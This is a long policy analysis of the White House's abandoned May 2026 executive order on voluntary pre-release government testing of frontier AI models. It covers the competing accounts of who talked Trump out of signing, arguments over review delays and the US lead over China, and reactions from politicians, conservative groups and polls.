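Earlier that week, officials who had worked on the order had briefed David Sacks, the former AI czar, on its contents. They included the science adviser Michael Kratsios, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and the White House staff secretary Will Scharf, according to a Washington Post account reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026). Scharf had to make sure that the people around Trump supported the text. He and his colleagues seem to have counted Sacks among those people, though Sacks no longer worked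 at the White House.

A senior White House official told Politico that staff believed Sacks was generally happy with the order and would support it. According to the Post's source, Sacks had said he could live with the order but had pushed for a shorter access period. A source who disliked the order told Axios that Sacks "hated it". All three accounts could be true if Sacks agreed without enthusiasm and the officials overestimated his support.

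The access period was still in dispute on Wednesday. In an early Washington Post report, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump delays executive order on AI oversight hours before planned signing* (2026), two people who had heard the plans said that some White House officials and some companies had resisted a timetable that could slow releases. One person expected the companies to commit to giving the government about two weeks' access to each model. The text that Politico later published still allowed up to 90 days. If both are right, Trump was about to sign an order allowing up to 90 days while the White House expected companies to give about two weeks.

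A list of the invited executives began circulating on Wednesday afternoon, according to NBC News' *Trump scraps signing of landmark executive order regulating AI* (2026). The list included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, despite his company's dispute with the Pentagon. Many of the guests worked in California and had about a day to get to Washington.

The senior White House official told Politico that Sacks began to raise concerns that night, including a fear that a future government could make the voluntary scheme compulsory. A federal official told the Post that discussions inside the administration went on late into the night, and that people still disagreed about how much the order would burden the industry.

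### Thursday 21 May

On Thursday morning Sacks called Trump. The White House official told Politico that he did so "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". The two men may have discussed the order earlier, since the official and two other people also told Politico that Sacks took his objections directly to Trump "in the days before its planned release".

The companies learned that morning that the ceremony was off, according to The Hill's *Trump's last-minute AI order switch exposes White House divides* (2026). In an email, the White House apologised for "any inconvenience this may have caused" and promised details of a future date. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that some executives were already in the air.

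A reporter for the political news outlet Punchbowl posted news of the postponement on X, and other reporters asked Trump about it at an Oval Office event on a refrigerant rule. Accounts differ on whether he answered in the late morning or the early afternoon. The Associated Press had published Binkley and O'Brien's *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (2026), with video of his answer, by 1:26 p.m.

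Trump said he had postponed the signing "because I didn't like what I was seeing". He talked about the American lead over China, the "tremendous good" that AI was doing and the jobs he said it was creating. He also said the country already had "a very substantial standard on AI", without explaining what he meant. WDEF's *Trump says he’s postponing AI executive order*, a CBS News report, points out that he did not name any provision he objected to.

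Later that afternoon Trump spoke by phone with several executives, including Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, and then told his staff that the order could not move forward, one person told the Post. He may therefore have made two decisions that day, first to put off the ceremony and then, in the afternoon, to stop work on the text, at least in its existing form. The federal official told the Post that the White House had not abandoned the order and would probably return to it.

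### Friday 22 May

Trump gave Politico an interview on Friday morning. He had "many" specific concerns about the text, according to Burns, Miller and Haslett in *Trump had ‘many’ concerns about AI draft policy order*. Asked whether any technology executives had expressed misgivings to him, he replied, "I was hearing concerns, but I was also seeing the concerns myself." He added that he did not want to approve anything "until it's done properly".

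At 11:26 a.m. Politico published the unsigned draft, so outsiders could compare Trump's complaints with the text. By that evening Musk had denied the Post's account of his role.

### Five explanations

The explanations are compatible. Semafor, for example, reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, with help from sympathetic officials, had persuaded the White House to drop the order.

| Explanation | Reported by | Kind of source | Denial or difficulty |
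|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks talked Trump out of signing | Cai and colleagues (Politico), the Post | A senior White House official and several other people, all anonymous | Sacks did not respond to Politico |
| Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied Trump by telephone | The Post, Axios, Semafor | Anonymous people familiar with the events | Musk and Meta say the conversations came after the decision |
| The industry worked through the National Economic Council and the vice president's staff | Semafor | Anonymous people familiar with the events | No details of who told Trump what |
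| Trump dislikes regulation | Axios | One anonymous source, with some support from Trump's own remarks | He signed a very similar order 12 days later |
| Too few chief executives could attend | Cai and colleagues, Nextgov | Several anonymous people | Trump did not mention it in his public explanation |

Trump's remarks, Musk's post and Meta's statement are the main evidence that does not depend on anonymous sources. They show that Trump stopped the signing, that he said he did so to protect the American lead, that he had heard concerns from other people, and that he spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg at some point. They do not show whether he needed persuading or who persuaded him.

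### Sacks's telephone call

Politico attributed its account of the call to a senior White House official and two other people. The official and one of the others said Sacks had told Trump that companies were already cooperating, and that government review before release would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. The Post's sources added that Sacks expected companies would in practice need the government's approval, worried about delays to minor updates, and thought a future administration could abuse the system. The officials who drafted the order disputed these points.

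The first of these arguments, which Politico's sources attributed to Sacks, closely resembles something he had already said in public. On his podcast, *All-In*, earlier in May, he called government approval before release a solution to "a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026), an AFP report that compares the competing accounts, quotes the remark. Sacks accepted that the danger from such models was real, but accused "AI ideologues or doomers" of using Mythos to build permanent institutions in Washington.

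Trump's explanation to reporters also matched what Sacks had reportedly told him a few hours earlier. This is weak evidence that Sacks influenced him, because Trump had already been talking about the lead over China for months.

The White House official had a motive to blame Sacks. Staff had spent weeks on the order, invited the guests and then had to send them home. Saying that a former colleague had gone behind their backs would have been less embarrassing than admitting that they had misjudged what the president would sign. But the Post, which also relied partly on officials, reported that Sacks had told the drafters he wanted a shorter period. That was awkward for them, because the published text did not include one. No source gave this as his reason for changing course on Wednesday night, though it would explain how he could agree to the order on one day and oppose it on another.

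The call has fewer independent sources than the number of articles suggests. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote the same White House official as Politico. Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) draws on earlier press accounts. A week later, Politico again attributed the cancellation to Sacks's call, in a report summarised by TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). This time Politico cited two senior White House officials, one of whom may have been its original source.

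Even so, Politico and the Post each described Sacks's intervention in detail, and their accounts agree on the main points: he had seen the order, staff thought he accepted it, and he then argued against it to Trump. Musk and Meta quickly disputed press reports about them, but none of these accounts includes a denial from Sacks. Of the five explanations, Sacks's intervention best accounts for the timing.

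### Musk and Zuckerberg

The Post reported that last-minute calls from industry leaders and Sacks helped persuade Trump not to sign. Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the leaders, including Musk and Zuckerberg, had warned him the vetting system could hold back AI development.

But the article's opening conflicts with the order of events it gives further down. According to one of the sources, Trump decided to postpone the signing after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders, and his calls with Musk and Zuckerberg came later. If so, those two calls could not have caused him to call off the ceremony, though they might have helped prolong the postponement.

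Axios gives a different timing, reporting that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. It cites no source for this, and Meta and Musk's company xAI had not responded when the article appeared. Semafor names the same three men but gives no times for the calls.

According to Pigman, Musk replied to the Post on X, "This is false." He wrote that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign," adding that he still did not know what was in the order. Meta likewise said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the president dropped the order.

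Both denials contradict Axios on the timing but agree with the Post's more detailed chronology. Neither man denied talking to Trump that day, and Meta's reported statement addresses when Zuckerberg spoke but not what he said. Musk's claim not to know the order's contents may well be true, but the White House had briefed xAI representatives on it that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. His company could have had objections even if he had not read the text.

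The denials also don't clear the industry as a whole. The Post's source mentioned unnamed "other industry leaders" who had talked to Trump before he decided, and one of Politico's sources said Sacks was not the only obstacle. The executives who had the most influence on Thursday morning may be people no journalist has identified.

Musk and Zuckerberg probably did not cause the ceremony to be cancelled, and headlines that said they did went too far. The only evidence on whether they influenced what Trump told his staff that afternoon is a single anonymous account.

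### Pressure from inside the White House

According to Semafor, the industry's campaign worked because Musk and others could appeal to "the accelerationist crowd" in the administration. Accelerationists want to develop AI as fast as possible and see most regulation as an obstacle. Semafor's sources said some of them were at the National Economic Council and in Vice President JD Vance's office.

The order plausibly had opponents on the council, but its director, Kevin Hassett, is not an obvious one, because he had compared the planned review of models to drug approval two weeks earlier. His deputy, Ryan Baasch, fits Semafor's description better, since a source credited him and Sacks with the clause ruling out compulsory licensing. Semafor does not name either of them.

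Vance's public remarks that week give little sign that he opposed the order. At a White House briefing on Tuesday, he declined to discuss it in detail (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). He said Trump wanted to win the AI race, but also that "we want to make sure that we're protecting people". When reporters asked about the security risks of new models, he said the administration was trying to balance safety against innovation. His staff could still have disagreed with the order privately.

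Kahn also mentions reported efforts to get Vance's staff to take concerns about the order to Trump, but does not report whether anyone did. This is the least substantiated of the five explanations, because it comes without a name, a time or a description of a conversation. If true, it would help explain how objections spread on Wednesday night, when officials were still arguing, but not why Trump acted on them the next morning.

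### Trump's own dislike of regulation

A source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". The same person called the order "unnecessary" and "just something doomers wanted", so they may have been describing what they hoped Trump thought.

Still, Trump came close to endorsing this explanation in the Politico interview, where he presented the objections as partly his own. He had also moved against Biden's AI order and the states' AI laws, so it would not be surprising if he reacted badly to a text that looked like regulation.

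Trump's general dislike of regulation does not explain the timing, though, because his staff had been preparing the order for weeks and he let them invite guests to the signing. Like most presidents, he had probably left the wording to others, and he may not have paid close attention to it until Thursday. When he spoke to reporters, he called the event a meeting and then a press conference before correcting himself to "signing". That fits with his having left the matter to his staff, though it could also be a slip of the tongue.

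He also did not reject every safeguard on AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he told reporters the same day that he had discussed the subject with President Xi Jinping in Beijing the week before. His instincts probably made him easier to persuade, but someone or something still had to draw his attention to the order on Thursday morning.

### The missing chief executives

The simplest explanation is that Trump wanted well-known guests and too few could come. Four people familiar with the planning told Cai and colleagues that this was part of the reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were expecting to send less senior executives instead of their chief executives. Some of Nextgov's four sources also mentioned the absences, though Nextgov found the reason for the postponement unclear. Two sources told NBC News that several chief executives could not attend, but NBC did not present this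 as the cause.

The absences themselves are therefore well supported. They also fit the short notice and the wording of the email, in which the White House treated the matter as one of rescheduling. A scheduling problem was also a convenient explanation for staff to give guests when calling off the event.

But a scheduling problem would only have required a new date, and by Thursday afternoon Trump was complaining about the text. He signed the revised order on 2 June without a ceremony, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026), so he evidently did not need chief executives to be there. He may have wanted to avoid a second public event after the first went wrong, but that would not make attendance the reason he refused to sign in May.

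At most, the absences made it easier to postpone the signing, since Trump had less to lose with three of the best-known companies sending deputies. One government official told Axios, "It could be CEOs, or egos in general," which suggests that some people inside the government did not know the reason either.

### What Trump and Sacks did next

Trump had spoken of "many" concerns, but the revised order he signed 12 days later was nearly the same apart from the shorter access period. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, citing people familiar with the discussions, reports that AI companies and Sacks had warned in May that 90 days would be too burdensome. It adds that Trump approved the new version once he felt that enough of the industry accepted 30 days.

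This makes it likely that the access period was the main practical obstacle, whatever other complaints Trump had. It is also evidence that he did not oppose all government review of models. But his senior aides had been trying to persuade him in the meantime, so his agreement in June does not prove that he would have accepted a 30-day version on 21 May.

Sacks welcomed the June order on the day Trump signed it. In a post on X, quoted in MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026), he wrote that the shorter period let American companies take part "without delaying new model releases". NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) also quotes him referring to discussions he had taken part in about the order. He did not say when he was involved, and the quoted passages do not mention the call of 21 May.

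His praise does not quite fit the account officials gave in May of his objections. If he mainly feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory, the June order did almost nothing more to prevent that, since it kept the same scheme and the same clause against licensing. He may have cared most about the delay all along, as his earlier request for a shorter period suggests. Or, having failed to stop the order, he may have decided to claim credit for the change he had won.

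On 8 June he returned to the subject of delay. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". By that estimate, a review that delayed a release for the full 90 days would use up a third to a half of that lead.

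## Would voluntary review have slowed US companies or become compulsory?

Opponents of the May draft made four main arguments: reviewing models would delay their release, the delay would make the United States lose its lead over China, a voluntary scheme would become compulsory, and companies were already cooperating without one. The last argument is hard to reconcile with the first. If companies could already show officials their unreleased models without losing time, review doesn't have to cause delay.

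### Delay to new models

Several competitors could overtake a company that held a model back for 90 days, because AI companies release models so often. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson's observation that six models had come out in one recent three-month span.

A company can also release two models less than 90 days apart. According to the database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 49 days later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 70 days after Opus 4.6. To give officials 90 days with GPT-5.5, OpenAI would have had to hand it over on 23 January, about six weeks before it released GPT-5.4. It might not have had a version worth testing by then. If OpenAI had also released the model to trusted partners first, it would have had to give it to officials even earlier.

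These figures are a stronger argument against a 90-day review than against review itself. A developer could have offered less than the 90-day maximum, and because nobody had set the hacking threshold yet, it is unclear how many of Chilson's six models would have exceeded it.

The argument also assumes that officials would start their review only after the company had finished its own work. But companies usually test a model and add safeguards between the end of training and release, and officials could test the model during the same weeks. The review would then delay release only if it took longer than the company's work. If a company needs 40 days between having a nearly finished model and giving it to partners, a review of 14 or 30 days would add no delay, while a 90-day review would add 50 days.

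David Sacks accepted much the same reasoning in June, when he said companies could comply with a 30-day period without delaying their models. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for this shorter period.

Published evaluations give some idea of how long the testing itself takes. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July. The British and American government testers, AISI and CAISI, published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later, though they ran only a selection of their tests. CAISI's longer *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 22 days after the release of that model, which is also Chinese. It covers science, mathematics and safeguards as well as cyber capabilities.

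A classified test might take longer, but these examples suggest that officials could learn a lot about a model's hacking skills in two to four weeks. Klaas Meinke, head of AI at the security company Hadrian, told SC Media that 30 days was enough because the risks were "known categories". Using the model to find and fix flaws in the government's own systems would take longer than testing it, which might have justified a longer period.

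Overlap would not remove every delay. If a developer changed its model late, officials might want to test it again. The draft also gave them no deadline for deciding whether a model was covered.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, concede that a company that takes part releases its models later than one that doesn't. But this disadvantage comes from making the scheme voluntary, and the compulsory testing that OpenAI wanted would remove it. For competition between American companies, the delay is at least as good a reason to make testing compulsory for all of them as to have no scheme.

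### The lead over China

Trump said he called off the signing to protect the American lead over China. His argument works only if review would reduce that lead, and if the lead is short enough that losing a few weeks or months would matter.

Researchers often measure the American lead by finding the earlier American model that a new Chinese model matches, then counting the time between the two releases. On 1 May, three weeks before the cancelled ceremony, CAISI (2026) reported that V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind. It performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro seemed only about two months behind.

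CAISI had committed in advance to a list of benchmarks, some of which were not public. Private benchmarks matter because a model may have seen the questions in a public one during training. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar difference across 17 benchmarks. Models whose weights anyone can download were 8 to 10 months behind the best closed models on private benchmarks, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

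Several estimates from later in 2026 put the gap at nearer four months:

- In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind on hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.
- CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had hacking skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. Its overall abilities were closer to those of a model from the previous December.
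- Epoch AI put the best open-weight models four months behind on average since January.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a gap of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the gap would close if both trends continued.

Most of these estimates compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. But the strongest open models are Chinese, so the estimates are a reasonable guide to how far China is behind, as long as no Chinese company has a much better closed model.

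Moonshot narrowed the gap further. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding tests. It adds that American officials had taken comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead. In October Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points, behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which had 58.

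Another index from the same firm, designed for comparisons over time, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro level with a slightly older Anthropic model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used that index to calculate a gap of 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, when the gap was 52 days. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the gap had grown to 93 days.

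The table shows how much of the lead would remain if review delayed American models by 14, 30 or 90 days.

| Measurement | Lead in months | Left after 14 days | Left after 30 days | Left after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall (CAISI, May) | 8 | 7.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Open models, hacking (AISI, July) | 4 to 7 | 3.5 to 6.5 | 3 to 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Open models, overall average since January (Epoch AI) | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 |
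| Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall (Raschka, November) | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | None |

A 90-day delay would have used up more than a third of the lead on the figures available in May, and all of it on Raschka's November figure. The opponents therefore had a good case against a delay of that length. But the table shows the worst case, in which none of the review overlaps with the company's own work and every leading model is covered. A 30-day delay would leave some of the lead on every measure, though it would use up nearly half on the November figure.

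The loss would not automatically grow with each new model. If every American model came out 30 days late, the lead in released models would shrink by 30 days and then stay there. The delay would compound, as some opponents feared, only if late releases also slowed development of the next model. That could happen if a company earned less money or learned less from its users, but its researchers could keep working during the review and use the finished model themselves. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between the laboratories' best internal models could be different.

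The gap was also wider in the hacking skills that had prompted the draft. In joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, the first model to complete it. But when the testers gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it wrote no exploits that could run an attacker's own code. The best American models wrote such exploits for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

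If Chinese models are catching up, defenders also have less time to prepare, as AISI points out. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI gave it, even with its safeguards in place. AISI also estimated that a long attempt at its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with the Anthropic models it tested.

Banks and hospitals would have only four to seven months to prepare, so they would need the best American models quickly. If the government's 90-day review had delayed the release to trusted partners, it would have left less time for the people the order was meant to help. This is a reason to shorten the government's review or give partners access at the same time, but not to abandon early access.

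Samuel Hammond, who was less worried about licensing than his colleague Dean Ball, raised a commercial risk that these measurements don't cover. He thought customers in Europe and elsewhere might trust American models less if a spy agency had handled them before release. The draft was open to this objection because it gave the NSA the main role. The government could have reduced the risk by putting a civilian agency in charge of testing.

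### From voluntary to compulsory

The draft stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise compulsory licensing, so any such requirement would have had to come from somewhere else. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a voluntary programme can become a template for a compulsory one. Skadden likewise thought the June framework could be a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

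Review could become compulsory if the government made it a condition of its contracts, as some officials had wanted in early May. Agencies might be able to do this without the draft order, but an official test would make the condition easier to write and harder to dispute.

Lawsuits could have a similar effect. After an AI-assisted attack, a victim might sue the developer and argue that a careful company would have used the government's test. The more companies took part, the harder it would be for one to explain why it had refused. Taking part would not necessarily protect a company, since the draft gave it no immunity. A critic in the Deseret News (2026) pointed out that nobody could blame the government in court if its review of a model proved inadequate. The effect of lawsuits is speculative because it depends on how judges would treat a scheme Congress had not created.

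Officials can also apply pressure informally, as they had already done in opposing Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. Kahn calls this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. The episode shows that the danger was real, but it happened without an executive order, so refusing to sign one would not have prevented a repeat.

Another fear, which Sacks reportedly raised with Trump, was that a later administration would make the scheme compulsory. A new president would still need a law to force companies to take part, but would inherit a working test and people who know how to run it. That would make compulsion only slightly easier, because the draft gave the agencies just 60 days to design the scheme, and a later president could order them to do the same.

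Earlier federal schemes give this argument mixed support. In July 2023 Biden obtained voluntary promises from seven AI companies, including a promise to test their models before release. Three months later he made the arrangement partly compulsory by signing an order that required developers of the largest models to report their test results. But developers only had to report, and Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, as Arnold & Porter (2026) note in discussing his usual preference for deregulation.

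By contrast, the testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 were still voluntary after 21 months and a change of president. These two cases don't show that voluntary schemes tend to become licences, though two are too few to settle the question.

According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, Ball argued in June, within weeks of the order, that the scheme had become the involuntary approval regime the opponents had feared and that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a model cleared. His evidence was strong, since the administration had just used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. The Brennan Center saw that move as a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

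But the agencies had not yet built the voluntary scheme when this happened, and the Commerce Department could use export controls without it. The opponents were right to expect compulsion, but there is little sign that the voluntary scheme caused it.

Some critics had the opposite worry, that the scheme was too weak. The Deseret News writer called the June order "tissue paper" and doubted that it would lead to the compulsory rules that more optimistic supporters hoped for. This criticism and Ball's complaint could both be right, because the officials who run a formally weak scheme can have other ways of getting what they want.

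### What existing cooperation lacked

According to Cai and colleagues, Sacks also told Trump that companies were already cooperating. This was largely true. Five developers had agreements with CAISI, and CAISI could test models' hacking skills. It had compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos and GPT-5.5, whose outer layers of safeguards were turned off for the tests. It used a public test of exploit writing and 285 hacking challenges it had assembled from a university's training platform. The Commerce Department was therefore already doing much of what the drafters wanted from the NSA.

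According to Kahn, CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to classified information that would help them judge a model's risk, and they lacked some of the advanced hacking expertise found in the national security agencies. The agreements of May 2026 partly addressed the first problem by allowing testing in classified settings and letting staff from other agencies take part. But testers do not learn which American networks are exposed, or which methods foreign intelligence services are using against them, just by working in a classified setting, and the NSA is more likely to have that information.

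The government could have dealt with this by lending NSA staff to CAISI. Hammond preferred a similar arrangement, saying that CAISI already had ways to work with the intelligence agencies and could put secret findings in a confidential annex to its reports. This would have kept most of the work in an office that publishes its methods. The drafters instead left CAISI out of the text, and PPC Land warned that companies already working with it might also face a separate, classified process. That would have added to the burden the industry was complaining about.

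The existing agreements also did little to give defenders access to a dangerous model. CAISI could test a model and tell the developer what it had found, but Anthropic had to design Project Glasswing itself. When it wanted to add more companies, it had no agreed procedure and negotiated with the White House instead. The draft would have connected the tests to choosing partners and, at least on paper, to repairing flaws.

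The plan would not have made companies' cooperation any more reliable, because a company free to refuse CAISI would have been just as free to refuse the NSA. It would also have depended on agencies that had lost many of their specialists. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reports warnings that the June order might reassure the public without changing much about how companies release their models. Sacks was right that the government could already test models, but the agreements he relied on did not settle who would get a dangerous model next or on what terms.

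### Settled rules or case-by-case control

Officials would have helped choose the trusted partners, so they could have favoured some companies over others. Merve Hickok objected in Tech Policy Press that an intelligence agency would help decide which organisations got privileged access to the most capable models.

The administration was already treating similar companies differently. Kahn reports that it had examined the growth of OpenAI's "trusted access" programme for GPT-5.5 less closely than that of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, although British tests had found GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Mythos. Officials may have had good reasons, such as a difference in the companies' safeguards, or they may have been influenced by Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Without published criteria, neither company could tell which explanation was correct.

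Ball called this informal approach "opaque and essentially lawless", and Frazier and Rozenshtein made his description central to their case for the draft. They argued that opponents had not kept the government out of AI by stopping the order, because officials would still ask for access to new models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. Chilson, who had criticised the gaps in the scheme, came close to agreeing. He thought the informal approach might already be open to arbitrary use, which might make the June order an improvement.

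Frazier and Rozenshtein admit that the scheme had drawbacks, including delay and the risk of favouritism, but think the threat to cybersecurity justified them. They add that large companies may hesitate to adopt new models if they can't tell whether doing so will expose them to attack. They offer no evidence of this, and plenty of banks were trying hard to get Mythos at the time. Their better argument is that after a serious AI-enabled attack, a White House with no process in place would have to invent one under political pressure and would probably go too far.

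Events in June support only part of that prediction. The administration did take drastic action at short notice, but by then Trump had signed an order very similar to the one they were defending, and it did not stop officials from improvising. A finished framework might have done better, but the one he had ordered did not exist yet.

The draft also contained fewer settled rules than its defenders implied. A company would have known which agency to approach and how long the access period could last, which is more than Anthropic knew in April, but not how officials would reach their decisions.

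This may be why Ball, whose warning Frazier and Rozenshtein used to defend the draft, called the June version a mistake. He thought it was creating the machinery for licensing while keeping the rules secret from the people who would have to follow them. He proposed that the government regulate companies instead of individual models. Government-certified independent auditors would check whether each company followed its own published safety framework.

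Such a system would avoid a fixed waiting period before each release, and a company would know in advance what the auditors would check. But auditors can hold a company only to the promises in its framework, so the government would need a way to deal with weak promises. It would almost certainly need a new law to make audits compulsory. Frazier and Rozenshtein likewise concluded that stable rules would have to come from Congress as long as a few telephone calls could change the president's mind.

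## How politicians, conservatives and policy specialists responded

Many of those who criticised Trump for calling off the signing had wanted a stronger order. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote on Substack that the planned review did not go "nearly far enough for a technology changing this rapidly". He was angrier about how Trump had reached the decision, arguing that America could not lead in AI if its policy depended on "whichever billionaire gets the President on the phone last". His office published extracts from the piece in *READ: Kelly Posts Piece on Trump Folding to Big Tech on AI*.

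Kelly wanted the government to test AI systems and build safeguards. He said people do this with other high-stakes technology, and cited his years in the Navy and at NASA. In the extracts, he doesn't say which agency would do the testing or whether companies would have to take part. The year before, he had published AI for America, a broader plan to spread the benefits of AI beyond the big technology companies.

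Kelly's explanation of the cancellation goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A call probably changed Trump's mind, but the best-documented one came from David Sacks, not from Musk or Zuckerberg. Kelly's complaint about the process doesn't depend on which wealthy man called.

Other Democrats also used the delay against the administration, according to the consultancy FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) of 29 May. This was easy to do because they could accuse Trump of giving in to executives without having to defend the order themselves. The delay may also have made Democrats less willing to negotiate over the administration's federal AI law. Earlier in May an industry source had said that talk of compulsory vetting was making them more willing, and Trump had now postponed even a voluntary scheme.

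Binkley and O'Brien reported on the day of the cancellation that Republicans were divided over whether to embrace the AI industry or side with sceptical voters. Some senior Republicans had already moved away from Trump's position. Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a proposal for a federal AI law, which the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, called "groundbreaking". Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed Trump's attempts to override state AI laws and had tried and failed to get a state AI bill of rights passed, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026).

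### The Humans First letter

Some conservatives had also urged Trump to go much further than the May draft. On Friday 15 May, six days before the planned ceremony, the group Humans First sent him a letter signed by Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist, and more than 60 others. Around three dozen of the signatories were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. Axios published the letter the following Monday. The group's chair, Amy Kremer, is a longtime Tea Party activist who has supported Trump since his first presidential victory.

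The signatories wanted an order requiring developers to submit potentially dangerous frontier models for testing and get "government approval" before releasing them. The May draft was voluntary and covered only hacking ability, while their concerns included biological weapons, financial market manipulation, election integrity and the country's military capabilities. They compared the most powerful models to nuclear material and aircraft, which the government already controls or certifies. Their request was much closer to the drug approval process Kevin Hassett had used as a comparison than to anything in the draft, and Trump probably could not have granted it without a new law.

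The signatories wrote that "no private corporation should have unilateral authority" to release technology that could affect national security without proper evaluation, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release*. This side of Trump's coalition distrusted AI for reasons well beyond cybersecurity. Bannon had been warning his audience about job losses for more than a year. Many religious Christians regard AI as a kind of "false god", according to Kahn, which may help explain why so many pastors signed.

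Some of the other signatories work on AI policy professionally. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. The letter came from an alliance of Trump loyalists, pastors and professional campaigners, so the number of signatories is not a good measure of how many ordinary Trump supporters agreed.

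Axios wrote that the letter put a vocal part of Trump's base at odds with the White House, where even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval. Daniel Schiff, a policy scientist at Purdue University, doubted that the letter would change much by itself. He thought the coalition behind it mattered more, because it had money, was active in the states and could reach voters through churches.

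Six days after receiving the letter, Trump called off an order that already fell far short of what the signatories had asked for. He seems to have lost little support among them, at least at first. "I know his heart and soul is with the American people," Kremer said in *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*, an early June AFP article in The Standard. In the same article, she complained that a ham sandwich from a street corner was more heavily regulated than AI.

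The article also covers protests against data centres. Companies are building many of these centres in rural areas that voted heavily for Trump. Megan Mullin, a political scientist at UCLA, saw "some simmering roots of an AI backlash" there but not yet a strong one. People who object to a data centre because of its water use may not care whether the NSA tests a model before release.

### What the polls asked

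On 22 May, the day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute released a poll of Republican voters. Kahn reports that 79% wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that pose a national security threat. His article does not give the sample size or the exact questions. Support for blocking models may be higher partly because the question, as Kahn summarizes it, assumes the model is a threat, while in practice officials and developers would often disagree about whether it was.

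The institute also had an interest in the result. On 3 June, the Future of Life Institute (2026) called for compulsory government review and the power to block releases, both of which its poll had tested. Michael Kleinman, its head of US policy, told Kahn that public opinion was "solidifying on both the left and the right" and that pressure for government action would grow.

Two other groups that wanted more oversight had conducted polls earlier in May. The Institute for Family Studies published its results in *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*, which Toscano co-wrote, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published its results in *National Tracking Poll* (2026). For comparison, there are surveys from Fox News (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public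 Policy Center, and the polling company Verasight (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026).

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | People asked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, in Kahn | Published 22 May | Republican voters | 79% for testing before release, 87% for a power to block dangerous models |
| Institute for Family Studies | 7 May | 1,000 Americans | 82% of voters, and 90% of Trump voters, for vetting models |
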